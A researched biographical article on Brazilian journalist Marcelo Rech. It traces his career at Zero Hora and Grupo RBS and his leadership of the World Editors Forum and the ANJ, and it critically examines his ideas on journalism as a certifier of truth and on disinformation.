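# Marcelo Rech: from reporter at Zero Hora to president of Brazil's newspaper association

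## How did Marcelo Rech rise from reporter to vice-president of Grupo RBS?

Marcelo Antônio Rech is a Brazilian journalist and the executive president of the Associação Nacional de Jornais (ANJ), Brazil's newspaper publishers' association. He spent most of his career at Grupo RBS in Porto Alegre, where he was a reporter for the newspaper Zero Hora, then its editor, and finally a vice-president of the group. On 19 August 2026 the ANJ reappointed him for another four years, according to its own announcement, published in Tribuna Hoje as *ANJ elege nova gestão para o quadriênio 2026-2030 e reconduz Marcelo Rech* (2026).

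Zero Hora is a daily newspaper that first appeared in 1964 in Porto Alegre, the capital of Rio Grande do Sul, Brazil's southernmost state. In 2011 it sold about 186,000 copies a day, which made it the sixth largest paper in the country.

Its owner, Grupo RBS, has newspapers, radio, television and online news in southern Brazil. Maurício Sirotsky Sobrinho, a radio presenter, founded the company in 1957, when he and three partners took over Rádio Gaúcha, a station in financial trouble. The Sirotsky family still owns the company, as The Trust Project's *Grupo RBS* notes. Its television stations are affiliates of Rede Globo, the dominant Brazilian network.

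The ANJ dates from 1979. Its member publishers elect a board, which appoints the directorate that Rech heads. WAN-IFRA, the World Association of News Publishers, does similar work internationally, and its World Editors Forum is for chief editors and other senior newsroom staff. Rech was the forum's president from 2015 to 2017.

### Reporter

Rech comes from Rio Grande do Sul and earned his journalism degree at the state's federal university. The fullest account of his career is WAN-IFRA's *Marcelo Rech*, a biographical note published while he led the World Editors Forum. He was 55 when it appeared, so he was born around 1960.

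Rech began at news outlets in Rio Grande do Sul and neighbouring Santa Catarina. He told Ernesto Yoshida in *Temos uma necessidade brutal de qualificação da cobertura jornalística sobre o agronegócio*, a 2022 interview for the São Paulo business school Insper, that he had covered farming many times in those years. He said nobody could be a journalist in Rio Grande do Sul without recognising how much depended on agriculture, and that the press there covered the Expointer, the state's big livestock fair, as if it were the World Cup.

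At Zero Hora he became a special reporter, covering mainly foreign stories and armed conflict. Yoshida and WAN-IFRA both list the Gulf War, the war in Yugoslavia, the end of the Soviet Union, the crisis in Cuba, and Mozambique among his assignments. WAN-IFRA adds the economic transition in Russia, five expeditions to Antarctica, several coups and military risings in Latin America, and investigative work inside Brazil. He did much of this reporting between the Iraqi invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 and his move into management in 1993. Yoshida says he covered Mozambique's civil war, while WAN-IFRA says he covered the United Nations intervention there, which followed the peace agreement of October 1992. He may well have covered some of both.

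Neither account gives the title or date of any article, so the list shows where he went but not what he wrote there. Speakers also usually supply notes of this kind themselves. The agreement between the lists is only weak support, since both may come from the same text.

### Editor of Zero Hora, 1993–2008

Rech became managing editor of Zero Hora in 1993. WAN-IFRA writes that from 1997 to 2008 he was editor of the paper and of "the other seven newspapers of the group", but the group did not have eight newspapers for that whole period. In *Manual Jornalístico e Práticas Contraditórias*, a 2005 paper critical of the company, Maria Berenice da Costa Machado examined RBS's annual social reports and found four newspapers in 1998 and six in 2002. Rech's remit therefore probably grew as RBS started or bought titles, reaching eight by the end of the period. Yoshida credits him with 15 years in charge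 of Zero Hora's newsroom, which matches the span from 1993 to 2008.

Over the same four years, RBS's workforce fell from 5,298 to 4,540, while the number of its business units rose from 39 to 48. Machado gives only company-wide totals, without separate figures for the newsrooms.

Machado compares the rules Zero Hora set for its journalists with what the paper and its owner did. The paper published the rules in a manual of ethics and style in 1994, a year after Rech became managing editor. Under these rules, reporters should be impartial and independent and give room to every side of a story. Machado lists eight points on which she thinks practice contradicted the code, and she names Rech in one of them.

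Zero Hora published its own opinions in a small daily column of little more than ten centimetres at the top of page 3, under the label "Opinião ZH". Machado argues that the full page of editorials in the middle of the paper expressed the views of RBS. At election time the company, not the newspaper, signed the editorials. In Machado's view, this blurred the line between the newspaper's opinions and the corporation's, which ought to be separate, and the corporation had far more space.

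Machado then quotes Rech, who was head of the newsroom at the time, as confirming the overlap. He had told readers that the opinions "of the newspaper or of RBS" (Machado emphasizes the "or") appeared only on the "Editoriais" page and in the column on page 3.

The editorial page she cites is from 3 November 2002, a week after the run-off in that year's elections. Rech's sentence is from 5 September 1999, so it was not a reply to criticism of the 2002 campaign, although the two appear side by side in her text.

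His sentence can also be read in a more ordinary way, as telling readers where to find opinion and implying that they would not find it in the news pages, a rule most newspapers would accept. Machado's narrower point still holds, since he plainly saw no need to tell readers which opinions were the paper's and which were the owner's. But one page and one sentence are limited evidence, and she does not compare the editorials with the news coverage in this paper, so her evidence doesn't show whether the owner's opinions reached Rech's reporters.

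RBS depended on the federal government for its broadcasting licences. Machado quotes Lauro Schirmer, an earlier editor of Zero Hora, who wrote that under the military dictatorship the paper could not defy the censors as O Estado de S. Paulo did, because the São Paulo paper had no television station to lose. By the late 1990s, the periodical *Versão dos Jornalistas* put RBS's share of the media market in Rio Grande do Sul at more than 80 per cent. Nelson Sirotsky, the founder's son and then head of the company, replied to such criticism that RBS had competitors in every segment and led because it was more professional. None of this was Rech's doing in particular, but it is why the signature on a Zero Hora editorial mattered more than it would have in a city with several strong papers.

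### Content director, 2008–2011

In 2008 RBS made Rech its first content director. His responsibilities extended beyond newspapers for the first time, covering four media platforms, about 1,100 journalists, and another 800 people in different departments and regions. Samantha Barthelemy, who interviewed him in 2011 for the World Newsmedia Network, gives the title as "general director for products". This is probably the same job, since both sources call him the first to hold it.

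Her interview is the best record of what he wanted from a newsroom. Zero Hora had run an integrated newsroom since 2007, his last full year as editor. Every journalist had to understand the other platforms and contribute to them, while many papers still kept a separate web staff. The paper also had a social media editor, one of the first in Brazil by this account, who watched how people discussed Zero Hora online and looked for material the paper could use.

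Rech wanted the website and the printed paper to carry different material. The website ran breaking news and multimedia, while the paper ran analysis, a range of opinion and exclusive stories. He reasoned that plain news was already abundant on the internet and that readers would pay for what they could not find there. When the paper had an exclusive for the next morning, the website ran a teaser directing readers to the print edition and published the full story only afterwards. From September 2010, Zero Hora charged for online access to stories from the printed paper, while videos, blogs and other web-only material stayed free.

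He also bet on very local news, and RBS planned more than 15 websites for small areas by the end of 2011. Rech argued that nobody online covered these places to the newspaper's standard, and that residents felt "protected and defended" when a large media group took an interest in the paving of a suburban street. The sites would also help the business by tying a distant brand to the daily life of small communities.

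Every day the circulation department asked around 120 readers what they thought of the paper, and Rech had a detailed report by one in the afternoon. Zero Hora also invited readers to send in pictures of storms, which are common in Porto Alegre, and printed the best.

Barthelemy's figures are flattering. Zero Hora reached 78 per cent of readers aged 20 to 29 in its market, all eight RBS newspapers gained circulation in 2010, and Rech said that the paper had come through the global financial crisis without cuts. But Barthelemy was interviewing an executive about his own strategy, before anyone could know whether the local sites would last or the paywall would make money. Virginia Fonseca took a harsher view of the same kind of company in *O declínio da notícia no jornalismo pós-fordista dos conglomerados multimídia*, a study of how multimedia conglomerates were changing journalism, with Zero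 Hora as its example. As her title suggests, she saw news in decline there.

Rech's argument hardly changed over the next decade. In 2022 he told Yoshida that only the first report of a world event has any value and that the rest becomes a commodity. He used to ask people in RBS newsrooms what they covered better than any other journalist in the world. The subject could be narrow. A reporter who followed the Porto Alegre football club Grêmio had to be the best Grêmio reporter anywhere, and a reporter who covered soya had to be the best on soya. When he lectured at journalism schools, he asked students what they wanted to cover. Half a dozen wanted to be music critics and about ten wanted to cover sport. None wanted to work on *Campo e Lavoura*, Zero Hora's farming supplement, and he would tell them that this was where the vacancies were.

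### From newspaper director to vice-president

In 2012 Rech became general director of the four RBS newspapers in Rio Grande do Sul, a job that was as much business as editorial. He told Yoshida that, as a newspaper director looking for savings, he once questioned a newsletter on the paper and pulp industry that cost 5,000 dollars a year. The manager responsible pointed out that RBS bought some 30,000 tonnes of newsprint a year for about 25 million dollars, and that one wrong decision could cost 5 million. Rech replied that they had better take out two subscriptions. He used the story to argue that people will pay for specialised journalism when a decision depends on it.

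The next year he returned to the editorial side as executive director of journalism. WAN-IFRA's biographical note *Marcelo Rech*, for a June 2013 conference in Bangkok, described him as newly appointed. The job included responsibility for the group's editorial ethics guidelines, which succeeded the manual Machado had used to assess Zero Hora.

In 2015 Rech became the first editorial vice-president of RBS. The founder's brother and then the founder's son had run the company, and according to Machado, it hired no outsider into its senior management until late 2002, when it recruited Pedro Parente, who had been chief of staff to President Fernando Henrique Cardoso. Rech was promoted from within after more than twenty years as an editor and manager. His last three promotions all came after Eduardo Sirotsky Melzer, the founder's grandson, took over as president in 2012. Melzer's reasons for choosing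 him are not on record.

When WAN-IFRA reported Rech's election as president of the ANJ in 2016, it still called him executive director of journalism, which conflicts with the 2015 date for his vice-presidency. It also said RBS had 18 television stations and eight newspapers, which was its size before it sold its Santa Catarina business that year. This looks like a reused old description, so 2015 is the better date.

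By then the company was shrinking. IHU (2014), the website of a university research institute in Rio Grande do Sul, reported that Melzer announced 130 dismissals in August 2014, most of them at the newspapers. He denied that RBS was in financial trouble, although circulation was falling at Zero Hora and its sister paper Diário Gaúcho. Rech was the group's director of journalism at the time. His role in the decision is unknown, but three years earlier he had spoken of getting through a crisis without cuts.

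RBS then sold six television stations in Santa Catarina, and its radio and newspaper operations there, in March 2016. Daniel Castro (2016) reported guesses that the price was between 700 million and 1 billion reais. According to Media Ownership Monitor's *Grupo RBS*, the pharmaceutical businessman Carlos Sanchez bought 75 per cent and the investor Lírio Parisotto bought the rest. Rech's vice-presidency therefore covered much less than his old post as content director.

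RBS further integrated its remaining operations in 2017, when it merged the online news of Rádio Gaúcha and Zero Hora into a single portal, GaúchaZH, according to Media Ownership Monitor's *Rede Gaúcha Sat*. The merger was in line with what Rech had argued for since 2007, though nothing ties the decision to him personally.

At some point his title expanded to editorial and institutional vice-president, the last he held at RBS. No biography gives the date he left or the reason. Yoshida counts 27 years as an executive of the group, which, starting from 1993, would put his departure around 2020. By their 2022 interview, he was working as a consultant, columnist and speaker and sat on several boards. A more recent note, WAN-IFRA's *Marcelo Rech*, also lists him as a commentator and mentions courses in management at the Fundação Dom Cabral, a Brazilian business school, and in media strategy at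 Harvard.

Rech still has ties to RBS, his former employer. Nelson Sirotsky, who headed the group for most of Rech's years as editor, represents Zero Hora as a vice-president of the ANJ for 2026 to 2030, in the directorate Rech leads.

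## What international posts and honours has he received?

Rech held international posts during and after his jobs at RBS. He joined the board of the World Editors Forum in 2008, the year he became content director, and was still on it in 2026.

In June 2013 the forum met in Bangkok and elected him vice-president. Erik Bjerager, who ran the Danish daily Kristeligt Dagblad, won a second two-year term as president at the same meeting, according to InPublishing's *Erik Bjerager Re-elected President of World Editors Forum*. Rech also became the first chair of WAN-IFRA's Latin American committee that year and led it until 2015. (WAN-IFRA's notes on him sometimes call it a board.)

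Two years later, in Washington, the members chose Rech to succeed Bjerager. InPublishing's *Brazil's Marcelo Rech Elected President of World Editors Forum* reports that Bjerager stayed on as a vice-president, alongside Wolfgang Krach, editor-in-chief of the Süddeutsche Zeitung in Munich. The presidency gave Rech seats on WAN-IFRA's board and executive committee.

His term ended in 2017, but by the time of Yoshida's 2022 interview for Insper he was again a vice-president of the forum and still a member of the executive committee. His committee seat no longer depended on his role in the forum. A WAN-IFRA list of the executive board, online in May 2024, names him as the member for Brazil and president of the ANJ, and Martha Ramos, a Mexican editor, as the forum's representative.

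He was also active in the Inter American Press Association (IAPA), a group of publishers and editors from across the Americas that campaigns for press freedom. He chaired several of its committees, and WAN-IFRA listed him as an IAPA director while he was president of the forum. Neither source gives dates for this work or names the committees.

Rech no longer held most of these posts by 2026. IAPA's *Authorities and directors*, as of April that year, lists sixty directors serving three-year terms. The only two Brazilians are from O Globo and an Amazonas paper, and Rech is not among the directors. He had also left WAN-IFRA's executive board by August 2025, when the association announced a new chief executive and published the board's membership. His name is missing from that list (WAN-IFRA, 2025) and from the one in Coleman's trade-press article, *New chapter as Peyrègne hands WAN-Ifra baton*.

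He may still sit on WAN-IFRA's much larger Supervisory Board, since an undated list from the association includes him. WAN-IFRA held elections in Marseille in June 2026. InPublishing's *WAN-IFRA announces new board members* doesn't mention him, but it covers only the people who joined or won another term, so his absence doesn't show whether he is still on the board.

WAN-IFRA's *World Editors Forum Board* listed Rech as an ordinary member in April 2026, under David Walmsley of Canada's Globe and Mail, with Ramos as deputy president. An author's note from October 2024 had called Rech a vice-president. The 2026 list has no vice-presidents, so the change may not be much of a demotion. The board advises WAN-IFRA on editorial matters and sets no limit on how long members may serve. Rodrigo Muzell, who runs digital journalism at Rech's former employer, RBS, is also a member.

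### President of the World Editors Forum, 2015–2017

Rech's first public duty as president was to give the presentation speech for the Golden Pen of Freedom, WAN-IFRA's annual press freedom award. WAN-IFRA dedicated the 2015 prize to journalists killed in the line of duty, and delegates in Washington lit 1,127 candles, one for each journalist killed since 1992. Rech had spent part of his career in war zones. According to WAN-IFRA's report of the speech, he said that freedom of expression could not exist unless journalists could work in safety, and he promised that the industry would not falter. At the same congress, the forum added Javier Garza, a Mexican journalist who was already its safety adviser, to its board.

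At that congress he also chaired a session called "Who runs the news?". The panel included Emily Bell, who directed the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University; Tom Rosenstiel, co-author of the textbook *The Elements of Journalism*; and Vivian Schiller, former head of news at Twitter. Rech asked them whether Silicon Valley was the new Fleet Street, and what it would mean for democracy if algorithms decided what each citizen learned. He remained occupied with these questions for the rest of his term.

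The forum's board took them up a year later in Cartagena, Colombia, endorsing five principles for rebuilding trust in professional journalism. Rech asked editors everywhere to adopt them. World of Print's *World Editors Forum asks editors to embrace 5 principles to build trust* (2016) prints the full text. Under the principles, editors should uphold values such as accuracy, independence and transparency, question and verify what circulates on social media, and make their brands a "trusted certificate of origin" for content. They should also go beyond bare facts to analysis and investigation, and let social relevance and truthfulness guide their work. Aidan White, director of the Ethical Journalism Network, endorsed the principles on behalf of his organisation.

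The text is general enough that almost any editor could sign it, and it includes no way to check whether newsrooms that adopt the principles follow them.

In the same week the forum released *Trends in Newsrooms 2016*, a report compiled by its staff, with an introduction by Rech. He used the phrase "next-level journalism", which recurs throughout the Cartagena principles, for a new cycle in which the public would again recognise what journalism was for. Rech (2016) accepted that editors had lost their hold on the production and distribution of content. He wanted them to drop outdated newsroom structures, adopt new forms of storytelling quickly and stop caring which platform carried the result. He also wanted them to act as "relationship managers", using their independence to mediate public conversation. The idea he cared about most was that journalism is "professional certification of content".

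### Journalists as certifiers of reality

Rech set out that idea most fully in an essay for the trade site GXpress in the summer of 2015. It begins with an exercise from a conference in Copenhagen that April, where about 120 newsroom leaders and digital news entrepreneurs were asked to imagine running a television newsroom. In the scenario, terrorists abroad have kidnapped a reporter from a rival station and will kill the hostage if anyone broadcasts the news. The rival's news director asks them to hold the story, and 95 per cent of the participants agreed. They then learned that the story had leaked on Facebook, in a post with more than 100,000 likes. By Rech's account, a massive majority changed their minds because there was no longer a secret to keep.

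He concluded that editors had lost control of their most basic decision, whether and when the public hears something. People on social media now made that decision, without the ethical code of a newsroom. Rech granted that this might do some good by making journalism more transparent. But he thought private interests drove much of what people posted, and that an anonymous user could now destroy a reputation with one click.

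Editors had also lost the power to rank the news. In the twentieth century, they decided how much space a story deserved by weighing its origin, relevance and public interest. Rech admitted that editors made mistakes, but he thought the great majority of newsrooms were committed to giving the public the best journalism they could. The engineers who wrote the ranking algorithms worked for companies that collected data on users to sell personalised advertising. He compared this to the sales department taking over the newsroom, except that nobody can argue with an algorithm. He cited Bell's suggestion that the most powerful media executive in the world might be the 26-year-old product manager of Facebook's News Feed.

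The third loss was money. Engineers, not publishers, had invented Google's advertising tools, AdWords and AdSense, which drew tens of billions of dollars a year out of the market. Rech blamed this and Facebook's share of advertising for the shrinking of newsrooms worldwide. Facebook had also just launched Instant Articles, which let publishers put whole stories directly on the network. The New York Times and the BBC were among the first to join. Rech reported that many people saw joining as surrender, while the publishers hoped to reach readers they could not get any other way.

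Rech called for a counterattack through better journalism. He accepted that the change was irreversible and did not want to demonise social networks. Since rumours and reports would now reach people first through their feeds, he argued, journalists should establish which were true. A certifier in his sense takes a rumour or report already in circulation, compares the different versions, investigates, and then decides whether to endorse it. He hoped the public would come to see professional journalism as "the ISO 9000 of information", after the international standards for quality management.

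In the essay, Rech also wants certifiers to go beyond checking facts by offering exclusive stories, spotting trends early and finding new angles, much as he had wanted the printed Zero Hora to do in 2011. His models included ProPublica and The Economist, as well as Vice and Business Insider, which he praised for their originality and unusual angles. Used this broadly, "certifier" covers nearly everything a good newsroom does, and the argument is clearer if it keeps to verification.

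Rech asked why anyone would want the certificate, since people born between 1980 and 2000 were said to care about content and not about brands. He conceded that this might be true, but answered that nobody likes to look a fool. People gain standing among their friends by telling them something new that turns out to be right, and lose it when someone corrects them. Readers would therefore return to whatever source saved them from embarrassment, and professional journalism, he wrote, would separate the village wise men from the court jesters.

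But a certificate is only useful to someone who already trusts the certifier. A reader who thinks a newspaper lies for its owner will not change their mind because the newspaper has declared a story true, and may well take the declaration as another lie. Rech wanted certification to restore trust, but he also treated trust as necessary for certification. After his election as ANJ president in 2016, he repeated that newspapers must be "professional certifiers of reality", and WAN-IFRA reported that he considered the rebirth of trust essential to this.

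To get an ISO 9000 certificate, a company normally has to let an outside auditor examine its procedures. Under Rech's proposal, newspapers would certify their own work, and other people's, on their own authority. The "certificate of origin" in the Cartagena principles is more modest, since a reader can confirm that a story came from a certain newspaper without believing the story. But the principles call for a *trusted* certificate, so readers would again have to trust the newspaper to vouch for itself.

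Rech never answered this objection directly, but his writing contains the start of a reply. In the introduction to *Trends in Newsrooms*, he wrote that trust would come from an obsession with setting out facts accurately and without bias, even against lobbies, PR agencies and political interests. Readers would then come to trust a newspaper through its long record and would not have to trust it in advance. His point about embarrassment explains how they might notice that record. Someone who looks foolish after passing on a false rumour learns that the source was unreliable, whatever they thought of newspapers beforehand.

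Rech (2024) also argued that news organisations depend on trust and so cannot survive if they give up their ethics. He made the point in *A precious good*, a World News Day column written mainly to argue that technology companies should help pay for journalism. In the column he also asked how people could trust any institution without the "certificate of credibility" that serious coverage provides, an idea that had hardly changed in the nine years since the essay.

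This reply is good for news that readers, including sceptics, can soon check, such as a report that a bridge has closed or a bank has failed. It is much weaker in politics, where people may never agree on whether a claim is true, and friends may reward each other for repeating what their group already believes. The fear of looking foolish can then work against an accurate newspaper. A partisan outlet can also keep its audience's trust for years while getting a lot wrong, so the need for trust doesn't guarantee honesty. Rech offered no survey or experiment to show which effect is larger. His argument is plausible as advice to a local paper with a good record, but much less plausible as a cure for distrust of the press in general.

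Rech's own opening example raises another difficulty. The Facebook posts about the kidnapping were true. Certifiers could have confirmed them, but that would have spread the news that the kidnappers had threatened to kill over. Verification helps against falsehood, but the editors in Copenhagen had lost the power to keep a true story quiet, and Rech's proposal would not restore it.

### Honours

There is no known record of Rech personally receiving a journalism prize, medal or honorary title. Neither the long profile that WAN-IFRA published during his presidency nor the author's note to his 2024 column mentions one. Such profiles and notes usually include major awards, so he probably has none of international standing, though he could have won regional prizes as a reporter that these sources left out.

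## How did he come to lead the ANJ, and what power does the post carry?

Rech sat on several Brazilian industry bodies before he became president of the ANJ in 2016. He belonged to the association's editorial committee, according to WAN-IFRA's profile of him as president of the World Editors Forum. He also served on the superior councils of CONAR, the Brazilian advertising industry's self-regulatory body, and of Palavra Aberta ("Open Word"), an institute that defends freedom of expression.

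In 2015 the ANJ chose him for the Social Communication Council, which advises Brazil's Congress on the media. According to Senate minutes of the council's meeting on 15 February 2016, Rech was a full member and one of four councillors preparing a discussion of how the economic crisis was affecting the media (Senado Federal, 2016). He sent his apologies that day, and Maria Célia Furtado took his place. She asked the council to invite one of the media owners' associations to a seminar on advertising restrictions, because she believed a free press depended on advertising. That belief helps explain why a newspaper editor would sit on the council of an advertising regulator.

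The council was also setting up groups to study the concentration of media ownership and the award of broadcasting licences. RBS had a direct interest in both, but Rech was absent, so the minutes don't show his views on either.

The seat probably brought him more contacts than influence. Councillors complained at the same meeting that the Ministry of Communications had run a public consultation on telecommunications without involving them. One member, Nascimento Silva of the broadcasting workers' federation, thought the council would look foolish if it invited the minister yet again.

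### The 2016 election and later terms

The ANJ elected Rech later that year, probably in August, the month of its more recent votes. He succeeded Carlos Fernando Monteiro Lindenberg Neto, the chief executive of Rede Gazeta, a media group in the state of Espírito Santo. WAN-IFRA's report on the handover gave Lindenberg's two terms as 2012 to 2016, so the 2017 start date sometimes given for Rech's presidency is wrong. Rech therefore led the ANJ and the World Editors Forum at the same time for about a year.

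Rech said newspapers should be "certifiers of reality" and win back public trust, broad aims close to what he was already urging on editors through the World Editors Forum. Lindenberg's parting message was more about business. He thought Brazil's crisis was easing, expected a better economy to make the industry's own problems easier to handle, and told newspapers to stay united within the ANJ. Neither set a target that anyone could later check.

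Lindenberg's two terms took four years, so each lasted two, and the ANJ would have voted again in 2018, 2020, 2022 and 2024. Rech evidently kept the post each time, though the evidence for some of these votes is indirect:

- **2018–2020:** He was president in 2019, when the Senado Federal held a special session for the association's fortieth anniversary.
- **2020–2022:** Yoshida introduced him as president in May 2022.
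- **2022–2024:** The ANJ's *Calendário Reuniões/Eventos em 2022* (2022) has an election for this term on 17 August 2022, and Rech signed the association's new statute as executive president two years later.
- **2024–2026:** He was still in office when the ANJ reappointed him in August 2026.
- **2026–2030:** This is his first four-year term.

If Rech completes his term, he will have led the ANJ for 14 years. Lindenberg served two terms, and so did Nelson Sirotsky of RBS, according to South Summit's conference biography, *Nelson Sirotsky*.

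### From president to executive president

When Rech took over, the ANJ's president normally held a senior job at a media company. Lindenberg ran Rede Gazeta, and Rech was an executive at RBS. Company executives also led other media associations. At the 2019 Senate session, Rech sat at the head table as both vice-president of RBS and president of the ANJ. He was beside the presidents of the magazine publishers' and broadcasters' associations, both executives of Grupo Globo, Brazil's largest media company.

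The presidency became an executive post in 2022, most likely at the election that August. The ANJ's calendar still used the title "presidente" in April, and an entry for late July listed a separate executive director. "Presidente Executivo" first appears on 25 August, eight days after the vote. Members may have approved the new post earlier, at an extraordinary general assembly on 7 July. The ANJ's present rules allow such assemblies for only a few purposes, including changing the statute, but the calendar doesn't give the agenda for this one.

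Rech probably left RBS around 2020, perhaps two years before the ANJ switched to a hired president. During that time he held a post designed for a serving media executive, though he no longer was one. The new arrangement suited him because a hired president doesn't need a position at a newspaper. It is unknown whether the ANJ made the change with him in mind.

### Who governs the ANJ

A general assembly approved the ANJ's current statute, the *Estatuto Social*, on 15 August 2024. Most of the association's members are companies that publish newspapers, in print or online. Only founding and "effective" members can vote. The founding members are the companies that took part in the first assembly, on 17 August 1979, and the effective members are mostly publishers that have produced a daily for at least three years. Smaller publishers of weekly or fortnightly papers can usually join only as non-voting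 members. The ANJ does not admit official gazettes or publishers with ties to the state or to political parties.

The general assembly is the ANJ's highest authority, and each voting member has one vote. Every four years it fills the twenty seats on the board, but the founding members name ten of the people who sit on it, one each. No business group may have more than one seat, even if it owns several newspapers.

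The founders could also block the choice of board chair by staying away, because the board elects its own chair and at least half of the members voting must be founders or their stand-ins. When a founding company changes hands, it keeps its special rights only if two thirds of the other founders agree. If a founder leaves, the others choose an effective member to take over its rights temporarily. In return, founders pay monthly dues 20 per cent above the normal rate, which depends on a newspaper's circulation or audience.

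The board controls Rech's job as executive president. Its chair proposes his appointment or dismissal, and the board approves it and sets his pay. The board needs only ten members present to meet and decides by majority, so six votes could be enough to remove him. The general assembly can also dismiss the association's officers, but that takes two thirds of those present at a meeting called for the purpose.

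Rech attends board meetings and normally writes the minutes, but he has no vote. His term is less secure than the dates 2026–2030 suggest. Elected members of the directorate serve four years without pay. The statute exempts a hired executive president from both conditions, so he can draw a salary but has no guaranteed term. There is no record of whether Rech has such a contract or what it pays.

### What the executive president can do

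His main power is to represent the ANJ in court and elsewhere, and to speak for the association and its members before federal, state and municipal authorities. He does not need a mandate from each newspaper, because the statute gives the ANJ a standing right to represent its members' general interests.

He also directs the organisation's work, prepares the annual report and accounts, and hires and dismisses staff within a plan that the directorate has approved. He calls general assemblies after consulting the board's chair. He calls and leads the directorate's meetings, but votes in them only to break a tie.

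The directorate as a whole makes many of the decisions that affect members directly. It admits new members, sets their dues, creates committees and can warn or suspend a member that breaks the rules. The rules include a code of ethics that requires newspapers to correct their errors, keep advertising distinct from news and publish replies from people they accuse of wrongdoing. When someone complains about a member, Rech opens the case and assigns it by lot to someone in the directorate, so he can't choose who handles it. Expelling a member takes a decision by the board, and the case then goes to the general assembly.

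His authority is most limited in financial matters. He needs the financial vice-president's signature for banking operations. He also needs the approval of an absolute majority of the board, at a meeting called for the purpose, to buy or sell property, spend funds outside the association's aims or borrow above a limit the board has set.

Formally, he is an employee with broad duties and little independence, though he probably has more freedom in practice. The board has to meet only once every six months, and the ANJ's 2022 calendar had two board meetings and five directorate meetings. Ministers, judges and reporters need answers between those meetings, and the statute gives that job to the executive president. After ten years in office, Rech also knows the association's business better than a newly elected board member could. But these advantages would not help him much in an open disagreement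 with the board.

### The leadership for 2026–2030

On 19 August 2026, the members met in Brasília and elected the new board, which then chose the directorate. The board kept Rech as executive president and re-elected Lindenberg, his predecessor, as its own chair. The ANJ's announcement in Tribuna Hoje doesn't say whether there was a rival slate. If there is only one slate, the assembly can elect it by acclamation instead of by secret ballot.

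The board also chose twelve vice-presidents, the most the statute allows:

| Vice-president | Newspaper | State |
|---|---|---|
| Maria Judith de Brito (finance) | Folha de S.Paulo | São Paulo |
| Ana Amélia Cunha Pereira Filizola (secretary) | Gazeta do Povo | Paraná |
| Antonio Carlos Moreira Turqueto | O Popular | Goiás |
| Antonio Carlos Peixoto de Magalhães Junior | Correio* | Bahia |
| Carlos Fernando Monteiro Lindenberg Neto | A Gazeta | Espírito Santo |
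| Francisco Mesquita Neto | O Estado de S. Paulo | São Paulo |
| João Roberto Marinho | O Globo | Rio de Janeiro |
| Luciana de Alcântara Dummar | O Povo | Ceará |
| Mário Alberto de Paula Gusmão | Jornal NH | Rio Grande do Sul |
| Nelson Pacheco Sirotsky | Zero Hora | Rio Grande do Sul |
| Roberto Clemente Santini | A Tribuna | São Paulo |
| Sylvino de Godoy Neto | Correio Popular | São Paulo |

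Under the statute, the board picks the vice-presidents from its own members. If it kept to that rule, twelve of the twenty people who can dismiss Rech also sit in the directorate he leads. Lindenberg's position is the oddest, because he attends meetings that Rech chairs, as one of the vice-presidents, but also chairs the board and would be the one to propose Rech's removal.

So Rech speaks for newspaper companies. The ANJ also aims to defend journalists' freedom to practise their profession, and publishers and reporters usually want the same thing when a court censors a story or someone attacks a journalist. Their interests can differ over wages, dismissals or the concentration of ownership, and there Rech, as president, represents the employers, despite his own years as a reporter.

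Older companies have more say than newer ones. At least seven of the twelve vice-presidents come from founding newspapers, including Folha, O Estado de S. Paulo and O Globo. Four are from the state of São Paulo, and none is from the Amazon region in the north. The directorate also includes regional papers such as Jornal NH and O Povo, not only the biggest national titles.

Rech no longer depends on a single publisher for his living, as he did when he was an RBS executive, which should make it easier for him to represent RBS's competitors. RBS still has a voice in the directorate through Sirotsky, but it is one of twelve, and there is no evidence that Rech has favoured Zero Hora.

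## What has he campaigned for as ANJ president?

Rech best set out what he wanted as president in his speech of 15 August 2019 at the Senate's anniversary session for the ANJ. Senado Federal's *136ª Sessão Especial* (2019) reproduces the speech in full. He defended press freedom, attacked a government measure that would have cost newspapers money, and said someone had to define who was responsible for the content that digital platforms spread. His demand that the platforms also pay for journalism appears only in later texts.

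The audience was friendly. Lasier Martins, the senator who requested the session, was a well-known broadcaster from Rio Grande do Sul and called Rech a personal friend and long-standing colleague. In the transcript, Rech thanks Martins for a session in honour of "RBS", though he must have meant the ANJ.

### Press freedom and disinformation

Publishers founded the ANJ under the military dictatorship, and Rech read its original mission to the senators. It commits the association to freedom of expression, thought and advertising, to a press without restrictions, and to human rights, representative democracy and free enterprise. Most of what Rech has argued for also combines political liberty with business concerns.

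By 2019 he was more worried about disinformation than censorship. By disinformation he meant false content created deliberately to make the public decide on distorted premises. He avoided the phrase "fake news" because the people producing such content had adopted it themselves. He argued that disinformation attacks the right to choose. Voters who act on invented facts still cast their ballots freely, but the result no longer expresses what they wanted.

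Rech told the senators that Brazil had not yet seen wide use of artificial intelligence and tools that copy voices and images, and he expected worse once it did. Someone could use them to fake a video of a candidate making an absurd speech, he said, and without preventive steps the country faced an "apocalypse of truth". Deepfakes had been circulating online for about two years by then, so the prediction was not unusual, but few Brazilian politicians had had to deal with one.

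The antidote he proposed was for society to value professional journalism, as he had already suggested in his 2015 essay on certifiers. He said the antidote "is not and never will be official control over content".

Rech wanted platforms to be held responsible. Cenp, which sets standards for Brazil's advertising trade, had recently classified every platform that sells and carries advertising as a communication medium, and Rech called this a first step against disinformation. Cenp belongs to the industry, not the state, so his support for its decision is consistent with his rejection of official control.

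The two positions are harder to combine in law. If a platform has to answer for what its users post, a judge or regulator must decide which posts are unlawful, and the platform has a reason to delete any that might be. Rech could reply that newspapers already answer in court for what they print, and that nobody calls this censorship. But an editor reads a story before publishing it, and no platform can do that with billions of posts. Rech doesn't say in the speech how far the responsibility should go.

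Some of Rech's allies saw a larger role for governments. Michael Golden, then president of WAN-IFRA, accepted a press freedom award in Brazil, where Rech was present as head of the ANJ. WAN-IFRA published Golden's speech, which must date from 2018 because it refers to the coming American mid-term elections. Golden said that social media companies choose what people see while denying that they are publishers. He acknowledged that it is hard to separate journalism from misinformation without weakening free speech, but said this only meant the companies had to work harder. He also wanted journalists to hold governments accountable for confronting the danger.

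Brazil has since gone further than Rech's remedy. The Superior Electoral Court, which runs the country's elections, set strict rules on AI for the 2026 campaign, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Restricting forged videos of candidates is a kind of official control over content, but a narrow one, and it deals with the case he had warned about. A newspaper can show that a video is false, but perhaps only after millions of people have watched it, which may be too late in the last days before a vote.

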